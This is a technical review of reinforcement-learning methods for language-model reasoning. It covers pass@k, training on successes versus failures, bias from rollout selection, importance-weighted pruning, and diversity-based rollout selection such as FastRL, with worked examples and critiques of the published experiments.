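Average accuracy doesn't show whether a model has lost some of its ways of solving problems. *Pass@k* measures the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. Suppose one model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, while another solves every problem half the time. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but their pass@8 is 50% and 99.6%. To estimate pass@k, an evaluator samples $N \ge k$ responses to each problem, counts the correct ones, $c$, and averages

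$$1 - \binom{N-c}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k},$$

which is the probability that $k$ of those responses, drawn without replacement, include a correct one.

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 MATH problems with eight rollouts per prompt. They then sampled 256 responses to each test problem.

| Method | MATH, k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 256 | AIME 2025, k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
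| Before training | 63.2 | 88.4 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 17.9 | 46.7 |
| Successes only | 74.1 | 84.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 18.6 | 43.3 |
| Failures only | 75.7 | 90.1 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 24.1 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 88.4 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 24.0 | 50.0 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 76.6 | 90.2 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 24.7 | 56.7 |

Training on successes alone raised single-attempt accuracy on MATH by 11 points but lowered pass@256 by almost 6. Training on failures alone nearly matched GRPO's single-attempt accuracy and did not lower pass@256. The AIME differences at 256 attempts are weaker evidence than their size suggests, because the test has 30 problems and each is worth 3.3 points. GRPO had a drift penalty that the success-only and failure-only runs did not, so the comparison isn't fully matched.

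The contrast was sharper on Qwen3-4B, which has a long-reasoning mode and a short-answer mode. Zhu and colleagues trained it in the short-answer mode. Negative-only training raised its pass@1 on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it scores in the long-reasoning mode. Positive-only training brought no improvement, apparently because it reinforced the short answers the model was already giving.

Their compromise, Weighted-REINFORCE, trains on both successes and failures but gives each success a tenth of the weight of a failure. If successes and failures are equally noisy, the best ratio of success weight to failure weight is $(1-p)/p$, where $p$ is the prompt's success rate, so a tenth suits prompts with a success rate of about 91%. This is a sensible fixed value for a model that already solves most of its training problems, but probably a poor one for a model that solves few.

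### How each update moves probability

The difference in variety is easier to see at a single token. The network gives each possible token $v$ a raw score, or logit, and turns the logits into probabilities $\pi_v$. Just after sampling, an update on a correct response raises the sampled token's logit in proportion to $1-\pi_v$ and lowers every other token's in proportion to its own probability. An update on a wrong response does the reverse. Here are the results for four tokens, with an exaggerated step size of 1:

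| Update | Token A | Token B | Token C | Token D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 30% | 8% | 2% |
| A sampled, response correct | 73.9% | 18.4% | 6.1% | 1.6% |
| A sampled, response wrong | 44.0% | 44.3% | 9.5% | 2.2% |
| D sampled, response correct | 48.5% | 32.7% | 10.9% | 7.9% |
| D sampled, response wrong | 68.7% | 25.4% | 5.4% | 0.5% |

If two continuations, A and B, both lead to correct solutions, rewarding A makes B less likely. B then appears in fewer samples, so it has fewer chances to regain probability. On a prompt that the model already solves, positive-only training repeats this process, and the model can drift towards a single solution by chance. Negative-only training makes no update on such a prompt.

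When A leads to a wrong answer, most of the probability it loses goes to B, the model's next choice, and very little goes to D. Zhu and colleagues argue that this preserves the model's prior knowledge. Words that the model is nearly certain of, such as routine grammatical words, lose little probability when they appear in a failed solution, because $1-\pi_v$ is small.

Penalizing failures can also concentrate probability. For example, penalizing D makes the already dominant A more likely. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found the same pattern in training. Entropy stayed higher when they put more weight on probable tokens in failures or improbable tokens in successes, and fell faster when they did the opposite.

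### Why negative-only training can collapse

Rewarding a correct response moves probability to a response known to work. Penalizing a wrong one moves probability to other responses, which may be no better if the model is weak, because its existing probabilities determine where the probability goes. If the model never solves the prompt, the updates can continue indefinitely, moving probability from one wrong answer to another and eventually to nonsense.

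Zhu and colleagues saw performance decline after hundreds of negative-only updates, but not when they trained with Weighted-REINFORCE. *NGRPO* reports that giving failures a fixed advantage of −1 easily leads to collapse. Whether a run collapses also depends partly on chance. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) describes two runs that weighted failures heavily and had identical settings. One stayed fairly stable, and the other collapsed after about 78 steps.

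Penalizing failed solutions also risks penalizing the many sound steps they contain. *ResRL* warns that heavier penalties may suppress content that right and wrong responses share. Near misses can still be useful, though. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites work by Hamdan and Yuret in which near misses gave a much stronger learning signal than random wrong answers.

### Which models and which metrics

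The good results from training only on failures come mostly from Qwen models on mathematics, where the model's next choice is often right. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that training only on successes and training only on failures both worked well where the model was already strong. Where it was weak, as on some logic tasks, training on failures brought no noticeable improvement, and training on successes was more robust.

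Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison on three models, using DAPO to train on both successes and failures. DAPO is a refinement of GRPO that skips zero-variance groups and loosens the upper clipping limit. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on either side alone raised the training reward, but less than training on both, and negative-only training only matched DAPO on pass@32. A 7B model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning got worse when trained on either side alone. Qwen3-8B-Base learned to guess answers without reasoning when trained only on successes, and its output degenerated into garbled characters when trained only on failures.

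Giving failures more weight than successes worked better than training on failures alone. Weighted-REINFORCE's average score across five benchmarks was 2.0 to 2.8 points higher than GRPO's on all three models, and about one point higher than DAPO's. Tang and colleagues rescaled DAPO's advantages on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and got the best validation results when successes had half the weight of failures.

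Positive-only training depends heavily on fresh samples. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, sampled 192 responses per prompt from Qwen3-4B-Base once, before training, and fine-tuned on the correct ones. The synthetic task was to filter and count integers, with at most 100 training prompts. One comparison used only the prompts that the starting model had solved in one to seven of eight attempts. Accuracy on 300 separate test problems was 67.3% before training, 66.9% after fine-tuning, and 77.8% after GRPO. Resampling from the latest model in three rounds raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy to 70.1%. GRPO's remaining lead could come from its use of failures, but it also sampled afresh at each of 300 steps and used a higher learning rate.

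Most of GRPO's gain was on hard problems, which supplied only 595 of the 7,961 correct responses in the fine-tuning set for the full 100 mixed prompts. Chaudhry had predicted that keeping only the prompts with mixed outcomes would recover most of GRPO's lead. Instead, accuracy fell by 2.7 points, about as much as it can change when the same model is tested on a different machine. The filter may have hurt because it removed 20 hard prompts, about 15 of which had a rare success among the 192 attempts.

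Neither method improved pass@64 on this task. The starting model already solved 98% of the problems at least once in 64 attempts, and the models trained with GRPO solved about 96%. With only 100 problems, that difference is too small to be meaningful.

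## How selection changes the gradient, and how to correct it

If a model solves a prompt 10% of the time but the update uses equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the expected gradient may differ from the one that all the rollouts would give. This difference is a *bias*, and unlike gradient noise, it doesn't average out over many steps. With 0/1 rewards the bias is mild, because selection changes how much each prompt counts but not the direction of its expected gradient. With finer-grained rewards, selection can change the direction too.

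### A prompt's weight changes, but not its direction

Suppose that rewards are 0 or 1, that the program chooses at random among rollouts with the same reward, and that it makes a single update straight after sampling, so clipping has no effect. Let $q$ be the share of kept rollouts that are correct, and suppose the program recomputes the advantages from the kept rollouts, as PODS does. Xu and colleagues give no formula for the resulting update, but for large groups one follows from the average gradients derived earlier.

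Each kept success has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$ and each kept failure has one of $-\sqrt{q/(1-q)}$. The average log-probability gradient is $\nabla p/p$ for successes and $-\nabla p/(1-p)$ for failures, and random choice within each outcome doesn't alter these averages. The expected update per kept rollout is therefore

$$q\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}}\cdot\frac{\nabla p}{p} + (1-q)\sqrt{\frac{q}{1-q}}\cdot\frac{\nabla p}{1-p} = \sqrt{q(1-q)}\;\frac{\nabla p}{p(1-p)}.$$

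Setting $q=p$ gives $\nabla p/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is the plain GRPO update. The update with selection is also a multiple of $\nabla p$, so it points the same way. Selection multiplies the prompt's weight by $\sqrt{q(1-q)}/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, the standard deviation of the kept rewards divided by that of all the rewards. At $p=0.1$, an even split ($q=0.5$) raises the standard deviation from 0.3 to 0.5, which multiplies the weight by 1.67. The table gives the multiple of $\nabla p$ at other success rates.

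| Success rate | Plain GRPO | Even split, advantages recomputed | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2 | none |
| 25% or 75% | 2.31 | 2.67 | 1.15 times |
| 10% or 90% | 3.33 | 5.56 | 1.67 times |
| 2% or 98% | 7.14 | 25.5 | 3.57 times |

The direction of a whole batch does change, because $\nabla p$ differs from prompt to prompt. In a batch with one 50% prompt and one 2% prompt, GRPO gives the 2% prompt's $\nabla p$ 3.6 times as much weight as the 50% prompt's, and an even split gives it nearly 13 times as much.

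These weights can also be seen as changing what the training maximizes. *Reinforce-Ada* (Xiong, Ye et al., 2025) considers objectives of the form $f(p)$, averaged over prompts. By the chain rule, each prompt contributes $f'(p)\,\nabla p$ to the gradient, so its weight is $f'(p)$. GRPO's weight is the derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$, and the weight with an even split is the derivative of half the log-odds, $\tfrac12\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.

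On the log-odds scale, raising a success rate from 98% to 99% counts about as much as raising it from 50% to 67%. The second improvement counts four times as much as the first on GRPO's scale, and 17 times as much in expected reward. A finite pool limits the effect, since 64 rollouts at a 98% success rate contain only 1.3 failures on average, too few for an even split of successes and failures.

So the bias is relative to GRPO, which doesn't maximize the average success rate either. A trainer might want the extra weight on hard prompts, but max-variance selection also adds weight to prompts that the model has nearly mastered.

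### With graded rewards, the direction can reverse

Suppose a model has two methods for a task, A and B, and the only thing it can learn is how often to use each. Rewards run from 0 to 10, and a group of eight rollouts looks like this:

| Method | Rewards | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 4, 4, 4 | 5.5 |
| B | 8, 8, 8, 0 | 6 |

If these proportions are typical, B is the better method, and an update on all eight rollouts makes it more likely. But the max-variance subset of two consists of the 10, which came from A, and the 0, which came from B. Updating on that subset makes A more likely and lowers the expected reward. Keeping four rollouts doesn't fix this, because the subsets {0, 4, 8, 10} and {0, 8, 8, 10} tie for the greatest variance, and an update on either one also makes A more likely. B is better because of its typical results, which are in the middle of the ranking, and selection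 removes most of them.

This can't happen if rewards are 0 or 1 and the program chooses randomly within each outcome, because the kept successes are then a fair sample of all successes, and likewise for failures. It can happen if the program breaks ties by something related to content, such as response length.

The PODS experiments also rewarded formatting, so the result for 0/1 rewards describes them well only after the model has learned the format. The result doesn't cover Kwon and colleagues' method, which selects by a continuous score. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that selection makes PODS behave off-policy and warn that it may be unsuitable where training needs strict on-policy guarantees.

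### Computing advantages before or after selection

A program can compute the mean and standard deviation from the whole pool or from only the kept rollouts. Xu and colleagues compared the two by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K, keeping 16 of 64 rollouts by the max-variance rule. Computing the statistics from only the kept rollouts gave higher accuracy for the same training time. They argue that this is because the advantages in each update then add up to zero, which makes them consistent with the data the model learns from.

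A baseline is meant to remove the noise from a push shared by all rollouts. One way to make this explanation precise is that advantages that don't add up to zero might bring some of that noise back.

We can test this on the earlier example, where 6 of 64 rollouts are correct. Max-variance selection keeps all 6 correct rollouts and 10 of the 58 wrong ones. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) treats the absolute advantage as a rollout's learning weight. For a correct rollout, this weight is $\sqrt{n^-/n^+}$, where $n^-$ and $n^+$ are the numbers of wrong and correct rollouts. It is $\sqrt{58/6}\approx 3.11$ when computed over the whole pool and $\sqrt{10/6}\approx 1.29$ when computed over only the 16 kept rollouts.

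| Advantages of the 16 kept rollouts | Success | Failure | Total | Prompt's weight relative to GRPO | Effective samples out of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the whole pool | 3.11 | −0.32 | 15.4 | 3.7 | 59 |
| From the kept rollouts | 1.29 | −0.77 | 0 | 1.7 | 44 |
| From the kept rollouts, then rescaled | 0.78 | −0.47 | 0 | 1 | 44 |

The last column assumes, like Goel and Li, that successes and failures are equally noisy. Under that assumption, the pool's advantages are the less noisy choice even though they add up to 15.4, so baseline noise doesn't explain the result. The noise in each rollout's gradient is independent, so making the weights add up to zero doesn't cancel any of it and only moves weight from informative successes to less informative failures.

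A different problem with a nonzero total comes from the GRPO objective's division of each rollout's gradient by its length. Without that division, the average log-probability gradient over all rollouts is zero. With it, the average is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{1}{|y|}\nabla\log\pi(y)\Big] = \nabla\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{1}{|y|}\Big],$$

which is a direction that generally makes responses shorter. A positive total, as in this example, pushes the model towards shorter responses whether or not they are correct. On prompts that it nearly always solves, the total is negative and the push is towards longer ones. Recomputed advantages avoid this. Even with the division by length, their expected update is $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$ times the difference between the average success gradient and the average failure gradient, so selection still changes only its size. Xu and colleagues plotted response lengths for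 their other experiments but not for this one, so it isn't clear whether the effect mattered.

The size of the updates could also explain the result. With the pool's advantages, the prompt in the example gets 3.7 times its GRPO weight, while an evenly split prompt gets no increase. Recomputing the advantages makes the weights less uneven. Adam largely cancels a constant factor in the gradient, but not differences between prompts. A learning rate that suits one version may also be too high for the other. Tuning the learning rate separately for each version would help distinguish these explanations.

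A simple correction, shown in the third row of the table, is to multiply the recomputed advantages by the pool's standard deviation and divide by that of the kept rollouts, here 0.291/0.484. This restores the prompt's GRPO weight. It shrinks signal and noise by the same factor, so the prompt's own signal-to-noise ratio doesn't change. Xu and colleagues didn't test this version.

#### Counting the same weight twice

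*Reinforce-Ada* shows that a correction can easily go wrong. Its sequential version samples more responses for prompts that need them, computes the baseline from each prompt's full pool, and trains on a small group cut from that pool, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers where possible. Xiong and colleagues want each prompt to have a weight of $1/p$, which corresponds to maximizing $\log p$. They reason that cutting the pool to a fixed size removes the extra weight that hard prompts got from extra sampling, so their formula multiplies the gradient by $1/p$ to restore it.

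But a balanced group with the pool's baseline already has extra weight. Its expected gradient is $\nabla p$ times the average leverage of the kept rollouts, which at $p=0.1$ is $(9+0.11)/2\approx 4.6$. Multiplying by $1/p$ gives a weight of about 46 instead of the intended 10. At $p=0.9$ the weight is 5.1 instead of 1.1, so a prompt the model nearly always solves counts for more than one it solves half the time, which has a weight of 2. Maximizing $\log p$ would give more weight to the prompt solved half the time. The method may still train well, but it doesn't maximize $\log p$, the objective that motivated it.

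### Random pruning with importance weights

A more general correction comes from survey statistics. If a program keeps a rollout with a probability of one in ten, it can count that rollout ten times. This factor of ten is an *importance weight*. With these weights, the expected gradient equals the full group's gradient for any rewards, as long as every rollout that contributes to the gradient has some chance of being kept.

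Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Group-Based Policy Optimization*, apply this to GRPO. They call the method DPPO, for Dynamic Pruning Policy Optimization, and present it as a remedy for the bias in methods such as CPPO. For each prompt, the program

1. computes the advantages of all $n$ rollouts and the average of their absolute values,
2. always keeps rollouts whose absolute advantage is above that average,
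3. prunes each of the others with probability $r$, and
4. gives each of the $m$ remaining rollouts the weight

$$w_i = \frac{m}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{1-r_i},$$

where $r_i$ is $r$ for a rollout that the program could have pruned and 0 for one that it always keeps.

With 0/1 rewards, the candidates for pruning are the rollouts with the more common outcome. Suppose 6 of 16 rollouts are correct and $r$ is 0.9. The ten wrong rollouts are candidates, and the program prunes nine of them. Seven rollouts remain, so each correct one has a weight of $7/16 = 0.4375$, and the remaining wrong one has a weight of $0.4375/0.1 = 4.375$. In an average over the seven, each correct rollout counts for 1/16 and the wrong one for 10/16, which is the total that all ten wrong rollouts would have counted for without pruning.

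#### The noise that the weights add

After weighting, the six successes have a combined advantage of 3.39 and the single failure has an advantage of −3.39, so one response accounts for half of the update's total weight. If that failure contains an odd phrase, the model learns to avoid the phrase as strongly as if all ten failures had contained it.

Under the equal-noise assumption, the noise variance is 4.4 times that of the full group, so the seven weighted rollouts give 3.7 effective samples. The same seven with their original advantages and no importance weights give 10.6. With 0/1 rewards and no division by length, leaving out the weights doesn't change the gradient's direction either. It only makes the prompt count about 1.5 times as much, which the program could undo by dividing the prompt's whole gradient by 1.5.

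When rewards are 0 or 1, importance weights within a prompt therefore have large drawbacks for the small problem they solve. They are more useful with graded rewards, where they can prevent reversals like the one in the example with methods A and B. They also make more sense when choosing among prompts, because different prompts have different directions $\nabla p$. DPPO prunes prompts in a similar way, using their average absolute advantages from an earlier epoch.

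Zhu and colleagues prove that weighting rollouts does not increase the variance, but only under a strong condition. The average squared gradient of the prunable rollouts, divided by $1-r$, must be no larger than the group's average squared gradient. At $r=0.9$, the prunable rollouts' average can be at most a tenth of the group's. If log-probability gradients have similar lengths, this requires at least ten common outcomes for every rare one. The main experiments used groups of five, where the ratio in a mixed group is at most four to one, so the condition would fail in every such group.

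The bound also applies to a single weighted rollout, so it leaves out the noise from averaging over fewer rollouts. For pruning at both levels, Zhu and colleagues derive a looser bound in which the noise within prompts can grow by a factor of about 3.0 at 90% pruning. They saw slightly larger fluctuations in the training loss at that setting.

#### Rounding and ties

The formula for the weights assumes that a separate random draw determines whether each candidate is pruned. The published algorithm instead prunes a fixed number of candidates, $r$ times their total, rounded down. This avoids some randomness, but the rounding makes the weights wrong in small groups.

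In a group of five with one success and four failures, 90% of the failures is 3.6, which the program rounds down to three and prunes. The remaining failure had a one-in-four chance of surviving, so it should count as four rollouts, but it counts as ten because the formula uses a one-in-ten chance. With two successes and three failures, the surviving failure also counts as ten instead of three. Using the fraction that the program actually kept would fix this. The survivors must also be chosen at random, which the algorithm doesn't specify.

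With 0/1 rewards, these errors mostly add noise and change the prompt's weight. But because of them, the method as written gives a biased estimate of the GRPO gradient at the group size and pruning rate for which Zhu and colleagues report their largest speed-ups.

Evenly split groups cause another problem. If 8 of 16 rollouts are correct, every absolute advantage equals the average. The rule allows pruning when the absolute advantage is *at or below* the average, so all 16 are candidates. At $r=0.9$ the program prunes 14, and there is a 47% chance that the remaining two have the same outcome. Evenly split groups tend to be the most informative, yet they lose more rollouts than any other mixed group. Pruning only rollouts strictly below the average would avoid this. Groups of five can't split evenly, but Zhu and colleagues also tested groups of 8 and 16.

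#### What the proof leaves out

The proof of unbiasedness doesn't cover clipping or the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Zhu and colleagues argue that clipping is mostly inactive when steps are small, and they cite work in which removing the drift penalty didn't harm reasoning. That result concerns accuracy, so it doesn't show that the gradient stays unbiased when the penalty is present.

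*Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* gives the gradient of the full objective. Each token's log-probability gradient still has a single weight, which clipping can set to zero and the drift penalty can shift. Whether clipping applies to a token depends on its probability ratio and the sign of its advantage, not on the importance weight, so for one update a correctly weighted random subset still gives the full gradient on average.

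The match does not hold over several updates on the same batch, because a surviving rollout with a weight of 4.38 moves its token probabilities further in the first update, so clipping stops its influence sooner. The drift penalty needs the same weights as the rest of the objective, since even a rollout with an advantage of zero contributes to the penalty.

#### Does it matter which rollouts the program prunes?

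Zhu and colleagues compared their rule with its reverse, which prunes rollouts whose absolute advantages are above the average. They trained Qwen3-4B on GSM8K with $r=0.5$ and without pruning prompts. Accuracy was 94.01% with the normal rule, 93.52% with the reversed rule and 93.85% with no pruning.

The leverage calculation predicts this order, since the reversed rule can prune the rare outcomes. But the gap between the two rules is only six or seven of the 1,319 test problems, and the standard error of each score is about 0.65 points. The rules may also have differed less in practice than they appear to. If the reversed rule rounds down in the same way, it prunes nothing from a group with a single rare outcome, because half of one rounds down to zero. When Zhu and colleagues reversed the rule for prompts instead, the gap was larger, with 94.24% for the normal rule and 93.08% for the reversed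 one.

None of these ablations removes the importance weights while keeping the pruning, so they provide no evidence about whether the correction helps, though they provide some about what to prune.

### One right answer and one wrong one

*ForkGRPO* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses weights that are exact even in small groups. It trains a diffusion language model, which generates text by filling in masked tokens. The method samples eight continuations from each of several starting points and scores them all. The fast version then picks one correct and one wrong continuation at random and weights each by the number of continuations with the same outcome.

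If two of the eight responses are correct, the chosen success counts twice and the chosen failure six times. GRPO's advantages sum to zero over the full group, so the two weighted advantages are always equal and opposite, here 3.46 and −3.46. Max-variance selection with $m=2$ also gives one success and one failure equal and opposite weights, so the two updates differ only by a factor that depends on the group's success rate. This is the same factor that restores a prompt's GRPO weight after selection.

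The proof takes the sampled group as given and uses the actual fraction kept for each outcome, so rounding can't affect it. The proof also applies to each continuation's entire contribution to the group objective, including any clipping. Jia and colleagues use the method only for 0/1 rewards. On programming tasks, where the reward includes the fraction of tests passed, they keep every continuation.

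On GSM8K, this selection alone made the gradient computation 2.26 times as fast and whole training steps 1.24 times as fast. Accuracy was 90.3%, compared with 90.4% when the model learned from all the continuations. The difference is about one test problem, and each version was run only once. Under the equal-noise assumption, the two continuations from a group with two successes count as only 2.7 effective samples out of 8. But each update covered 64 prompts with four groups each, which may have averaged out much of the added noise.

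## Selecting rollouts that differ in content

A selection rule based only on rewards can't distinguish one correct solution from another. Suppose 32 of 64 rollouts are correct and two of those use an unusual method. Max-variance selection of 16 rollouts keeps eight correct ones, and a random choice of eight misses both unusual solutions 56% of the time. Finer-grained rewards don't necessarily help. *DRA-GRPO* (2025) shows two correct solutions to the same problem that use very different reasoning but received nearly equal rewards, 2.782 and 2.855.

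### Why training favours the commonest correct solution

The expected reward depends only on the total probability of correct responses, so a model that always writes the same correct solution scores as well as one that alternates among five. In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) argue that GRPO still pushes models towards a single solution.

Suppose a model writes solution A 30% of the time and solution B 10% of the time, and both are correct. A group of eight contains 2.4 copies of A and 0.8 of B on average. Every correct rollout has the same advantage, so A gets three times as large a push as B. In a simplified model where each solution is a single choice with its own logit, the expected change in their ratio after one update is

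$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Delta \log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}\Big] = \eta\, n\, A^{+}\,\big(\pi(A)-\pi(B)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $n$ the group size and $A^{+}$ the advantage of a success. The change is positive whenever A is more common, and it grows as the gap widens. Rare solutions also tend to drop out of the sample. At a probability of 10%, B is missing from 43% of groups of eight, and at 1% it is missing from 92%.

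Lochab and colleagues call the first step sampling bias, although the gradient estimate is statistically unbiased. The exact gradient also favours A, because raising the logit of a common solution increases the success rate more than raising that of a rare one. Random sampling also breaks ties between equally likely solutions. In an experiment with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct and equally likely at the start, all five runs came to favour one correct output, but not always the same one. When the three started in the ratio 4:2:1, every run came to favour the most common one.

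The parameters of a real language model affect many solutions at once, so the formula is only a rough guide. The narrowing also spreads from one prompt to another. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that reinforcement learning reduced the variety of answers even on training questions that the model had never solved, which contributed no gradient.

### FastRL: discarding near-duplicates

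FastRL, which Yang and colleagues published in September 2026, selects finished rollouts by both advantage and text. It works as follows:

1. The program scores all the rollouts for a prompt and computes their advantages.
2. It divides them into sets with exactly equal advantages. The reward is 0.5 for the right format plus 1 for a correct answer, so there are at most four sets.
3. Within each set, it measures how much the texts overlap. It lists the distinct short sequences of consecutive tokens in each rollout, then divides the number that two rollouts share by the number that appear in either. This ratio is the *Jaccard similarity*.
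4. It goes through the set one rollout at a time and keeps a rollout only if its similarity to every rollout already kept is at most 0.2.
5. It updates on the kept rollouts from all the sets, using their original advantages.

One example uses four short answers to "What is 12 × 15?", two-word sequences, and a reward that depends only on correctness.

| Rollout | Text | Advantage | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
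| 1 | ten twelves make 120, five make 60, total 180 | +0.58 | Keep, as the first in its set |
| 2 | ten twelves make 120, five make 60, sum 180 | +0.58 | Discard, since it shares 6 of 10 word pairs with rollout 1 |
| 3 | thirty twelves make 360, half is 180 | +0.58 | Keep, since it shares only 1 of 13 with rollout 1 |
| 4 | ten twelves make 120, five make 50, total 170 | −1.73 | Keep, as the only one in its set |

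Rollout 4 shares 5 of 11 word pairs with rollout 1, but the program never compares them because their advantages differ. This is sensible because a right and a wrong answer that are otherwise almost identical help isolate the mistake.

The result can depend on the order the program considers the rollouts in. If rollout 2 overlapped with both 1 and 3, but 1 and 3 didn't overlap with each other, the program would keep two rollouts if it started with rollout 1 and only one if it started with rollout 2. The published algorithm sorts rollouts by absolute advantage, which doesn't determine their order within a set.

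FastRL also adjusts how many rollouts it samples. If few rollouts remain after pruning, it samples fewer per prompt in the next pass through the data, though never fewer than two.

### Is a similar rollout redundant?

Yang and colleagues justify comparing texts by showing that text overlap is related to gradient similarity. They sampled 2,048 rollouts to 256 questions from each of two datasets, and compared the overlap of rollouts that had equal advantages with the cosine similarity of their actual gradients. The two measures were strongly and positively correlated, which is plausible because a rollout's gradient is a sum over its tokens. The correlation supports using overlap instead of comparing gradients, which takes more compute. However, pruning needs overlap to rank pairs correctly within one question, and if the correlation pooled pairs from different questions, part of it could come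 from differences between questions.

If two rollouts have identical gradients, processing one of them and doubling its weight gives the same update for half the work. FastRL processes one but doesn't double its weight, so pruning changes the update. In the example, the method used in rollouts 1 and 2 had two thirds of the weight given to successes before pruning and has half afterward.

FastRL therefore saves computation and also counteracts the drift towards common solutions. In the simplified model, keeping one copy each of A and B gives their logits the same direct push, which removes the main cause of the drift. But the kept successes are not a random sample of all successes, so the expected update may not point along $\nabla p$, as it would if the program chose randomly within each outcome.

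This reweighting is harder to justify for failures. Suppose five of six failures contain the same slip and the sixth is gibberish. The slip accounts for far more of the lost reward, but after pruning it may count only once, the same as the gibberish. Gibberish also shares few word sequences with other responses, so the overlap test rarely removes it.

### Speed and accuracy on visual reasoning

Yang and colleagues tested FastRL mainly on models that accept images. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct on two sets of geometry problems, starting with eight rollouts per prompt. On the 7B model, they added FastRL to GRPO, DAPO and GSPO (a variant of GRPO that computes probability ratios over whole responses). On the 8B model, they compared it with GRPO.

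Over these eight comparisons, FastRL made training 2.07 times as fast on average and raised average accuracy on four other visual mathematics benchmarks by 1.64 percentage points. CPPO was 1.47 times as fast as the baselines and 0.3 points more accurate in the same comparisons. Each result comes from a single training run.

An ablation on the 7B model and one of the geometry sets, Geometry3K, separates the effect of advantages from that of text:

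| Rollouts used in the update | Average accuracy | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| All (GRPO) | 51.32% | 1 |
| Random 75% | 51.78% | 1.27 |
| Random 50% | 51.59% | 1.60 |
| Random 25% | 50.08% | 2.10 |
| One at random for each advantage value | 52.09% | 2.35 |
| FastRL | 52.63% | 2.14 |

Keeping one rollout per advantage value requires no comparison of texts, yet it accounts for more than half of the accuracy gain and is faster than the full method. The overlap test adds another 0.54 points, but this could easily be chance, since discarding a random quarter of the rollouts added 0.46 points over GRPO. FastRL also keeps more rollouts than the one-per-value rule. A fairer test of the text comparison would keep as many rollouts from each set as FastRL does, but choose them at random.

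FastRL seems to keep little more than one rollout per advantage value. On the other geometry set, training took 49.4 hours when the program discarded rollouts with more than 40% overlap, 25.7 hours with the 20% limit, and 24.1 hours with one rollout per value. Most answers to the same question apparently share more than 20% of their token sequences, so the rule discards many rollouts that aren't close copies. Yang and colleagues chose the 20% limit because accuracy peaked there on the benchmarks they report, which probably makes the gain look somewhat larger than it is.

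In the main experiments, pruning changed the number of updates per round of sampling as well as which rollouts were kept, so part of the gain may come from the change in updates. When Yang and colleagues later gave every method four updates per round on Geometry3K, an improved version of FastRL was 2.9 times as fast as GRPO, but its peak validation accuracy was similar.

The pass@16 results fit the idea that pruning preserves variety. On the 7B model, FastRL scored higher than GRPO on average pass@16 by 3.15 and 2.14 points with the two training sets, while its single-attempt accuracy was about 1.3 points higher with both. Yang and colleagues didn't report pass@16 for the one-per-value rule, so it isn't clear whether the text comparison contributed to the pass@16 gains.

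### Few direct tests with text models

Few studies have directly tested content-based selection on text-only models. Yang and colleagues ran one, training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on MATH. FastRL was 2.30 times as fast as GRPO and reached 73.0% accuracy, compared with 72.3% for GRPO, a difference of nine problems out of 1,250 in the test set. Both averaged 7.5% on four years of AIME problems. CPPO was 1.85 times as fast as GRPO and reached 71.9% on MATH.

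In *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs*, Ziems, Soylu and colleagues (2025) train programs that call a language model several times. One step of their algorithm picks diverse elements from each group, but their main experiments don't test that step separately from the rest of the method.

In related work on supervised training, *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models on either diverse or similar solutions, then gave both versions the same reinforcement learning. The models fine-tuned on diverse solutions did better on every metric across a collection of reasoning tasks, at two model sizes and two selection budgets. This suggests that variety in training text can matter, but the models learned from the selected solutions by imitation, not by using them as rollouts in a policy gradient.

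Other methods select rollouts by length or while sampling is still under way. *DARTS* (2026) samples extra rollouts and keeps mostly short ones, plus a few of the longest complete ones, to encourage concise answers while preserving the model's ability to reason at length. *Lookahead Tree-Based Rollouts for Enhanced Trajectory-Level Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) branches a partial response, continues each branch for a fixed number of tokens, and drops branches whose text is still too similar to their parent's.

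### Measuring the variety of a whole set

FastRL compares rollouts in pairs, but a program choosing a subset of a fixed size needs a measure for the whole subset. The program could, for example, use a separate network to turn each response into an *embedding*, a vector that points in a similar direction to the vectors of texts with similar meanings. It could then choose the subset with the greatest average distance between embeddings.

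The trouble is that average distance can favour a few tight clusters. Take two sets of four responses, and define distance as one minus cosine similarity:

| Set | Average distance | Determinant |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical pairs, with similarity 0 between the pairs | 0.67 | 0 |
| Four different responses, with similarity 0.4 between any two | 0.60 | 0.48 |

The first set contains only two distinct responses, yet its average distance is greater than the second set's. Its determinant, $\det L$, is smaller, where $L$ is the matrix of similarities between all pairs of responses in a set. The determinant equals the squared volume of the box whose edges are the embedding vectors. For two vectors of length 1 with similarity $c$, this is $1-c^2$. Adding a copy of an existing response makes the box flat, so its volume is zero however far apart the other responses are.

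A *determinantal point process* chooses a subset at random, with probability proportional to the subset's determinant. A program can instead search for the subset with the largest determinant. Choosing four of 16 rollouts leaves only 1,820 subsets to check. For larger pools, the program can start with one rollout and repeatedly add the one that increases the determinant most. Selecting separately from the correct and incorrect rollouts would preserve the contrast in rewards.

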